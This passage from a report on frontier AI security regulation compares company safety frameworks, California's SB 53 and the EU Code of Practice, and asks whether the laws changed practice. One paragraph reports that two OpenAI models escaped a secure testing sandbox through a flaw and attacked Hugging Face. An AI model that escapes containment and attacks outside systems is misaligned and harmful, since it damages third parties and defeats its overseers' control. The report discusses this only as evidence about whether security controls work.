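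METR compared 12 published company policies in December 2025 and found that 11 covered weight security, all except that of the South Korean company Naver. Weight security was one of the most widely shared subjects; by comparison, only nine of the policies had capability thresholds. By then 20 companies had promised to publish such policies, and the comparison leaves out the eight that hadn't, so it may make the industry look more careful than it was.

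The third comparison, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), is a METR guide for staff at AI companies that compares the rules themselves, SB 53 and the Code. On security, it contrasts SB 53's binding descriptions with the Code's Security Goal. It also lists weight exfiltration as reportable to the AI Office within five days, with no condition that it cause harm.

A company could satisfy both the Code and SB 53 with one document, as OpenAI has tried to do. The latest version of METR's sample framework marks which sentences come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Polished wording is poor evidence of good security, because anyone can quickly copy the sample, and METR itself doesn't believe that the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

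Documents can show what a company promised and when it changed the promise, but not whether the controls work. OpenAI states in its framework that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. Yet the two models that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped a secure testing environment by exploiting a flaw, and that environment may have been exactly the kind of sandbox OpenAI described.

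It is also hard to tell why a document doesn't mention a particular security control. The company might not have the control, might want to hide it from attackers, or might have been advised by its lawyers to avoid making a legally enforceable commitment.

### Whether the laws changed behaviour

The laws may mostly have recorded what careful companies already did. Anthropic describes much of its own compliance framework as an "evolution of practices we've followed for years". The company has an interest in saying so, but dated documents support the claim. It published its planned controls in October 2024 and activated ASL-3 in May 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before the EU's duties applied. The 11 policies that METR identified as covering weight security also began as voluntary documents.

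This evidence doesn't completely rule out the influence of law. The EU had adopted the AI Act by mid-2024, and California's legislature had passed SB 1047 that August. A company planning its security in October 2024 knew rules were likely and may have wanted to prepare for them or to persuade legislators they weren't needed.

The laws may instead have changed what companies do. The best evidence is OpenAI's list of controls, whose headings match the Code's almost word for word. The timing of Google's update is also consistent with this, since it came less than four months before the Commission gained the power to fine. Neither shows that the companies added new controls. OpenAI could have rearranged a description of existing ones, and Google says it revised its framework because its research and understanding of risk had evolved.

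Dangerous models have probably had a more direct effect on security than either law. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the Hugging Face attack until it had stronger controls. OpenAI has since described stronger isolation for its research and wider monitoring of models during training and testing. No regulator had ordered these changes. Concern for its reputation may have been enough to prompt them, though OpenAI also knew that European enforcement was about to start.

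The laws' clearest effect so far is to make it harder for companies to back away from their commitments. Anthropic argued in 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning them. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly weakened its own commitments and explained why, but those commitments were in its voluntary policy. If it had weakened its legal framework in the same way, SB 53 would have required it to justify the change publicly but would not have prevented the change.
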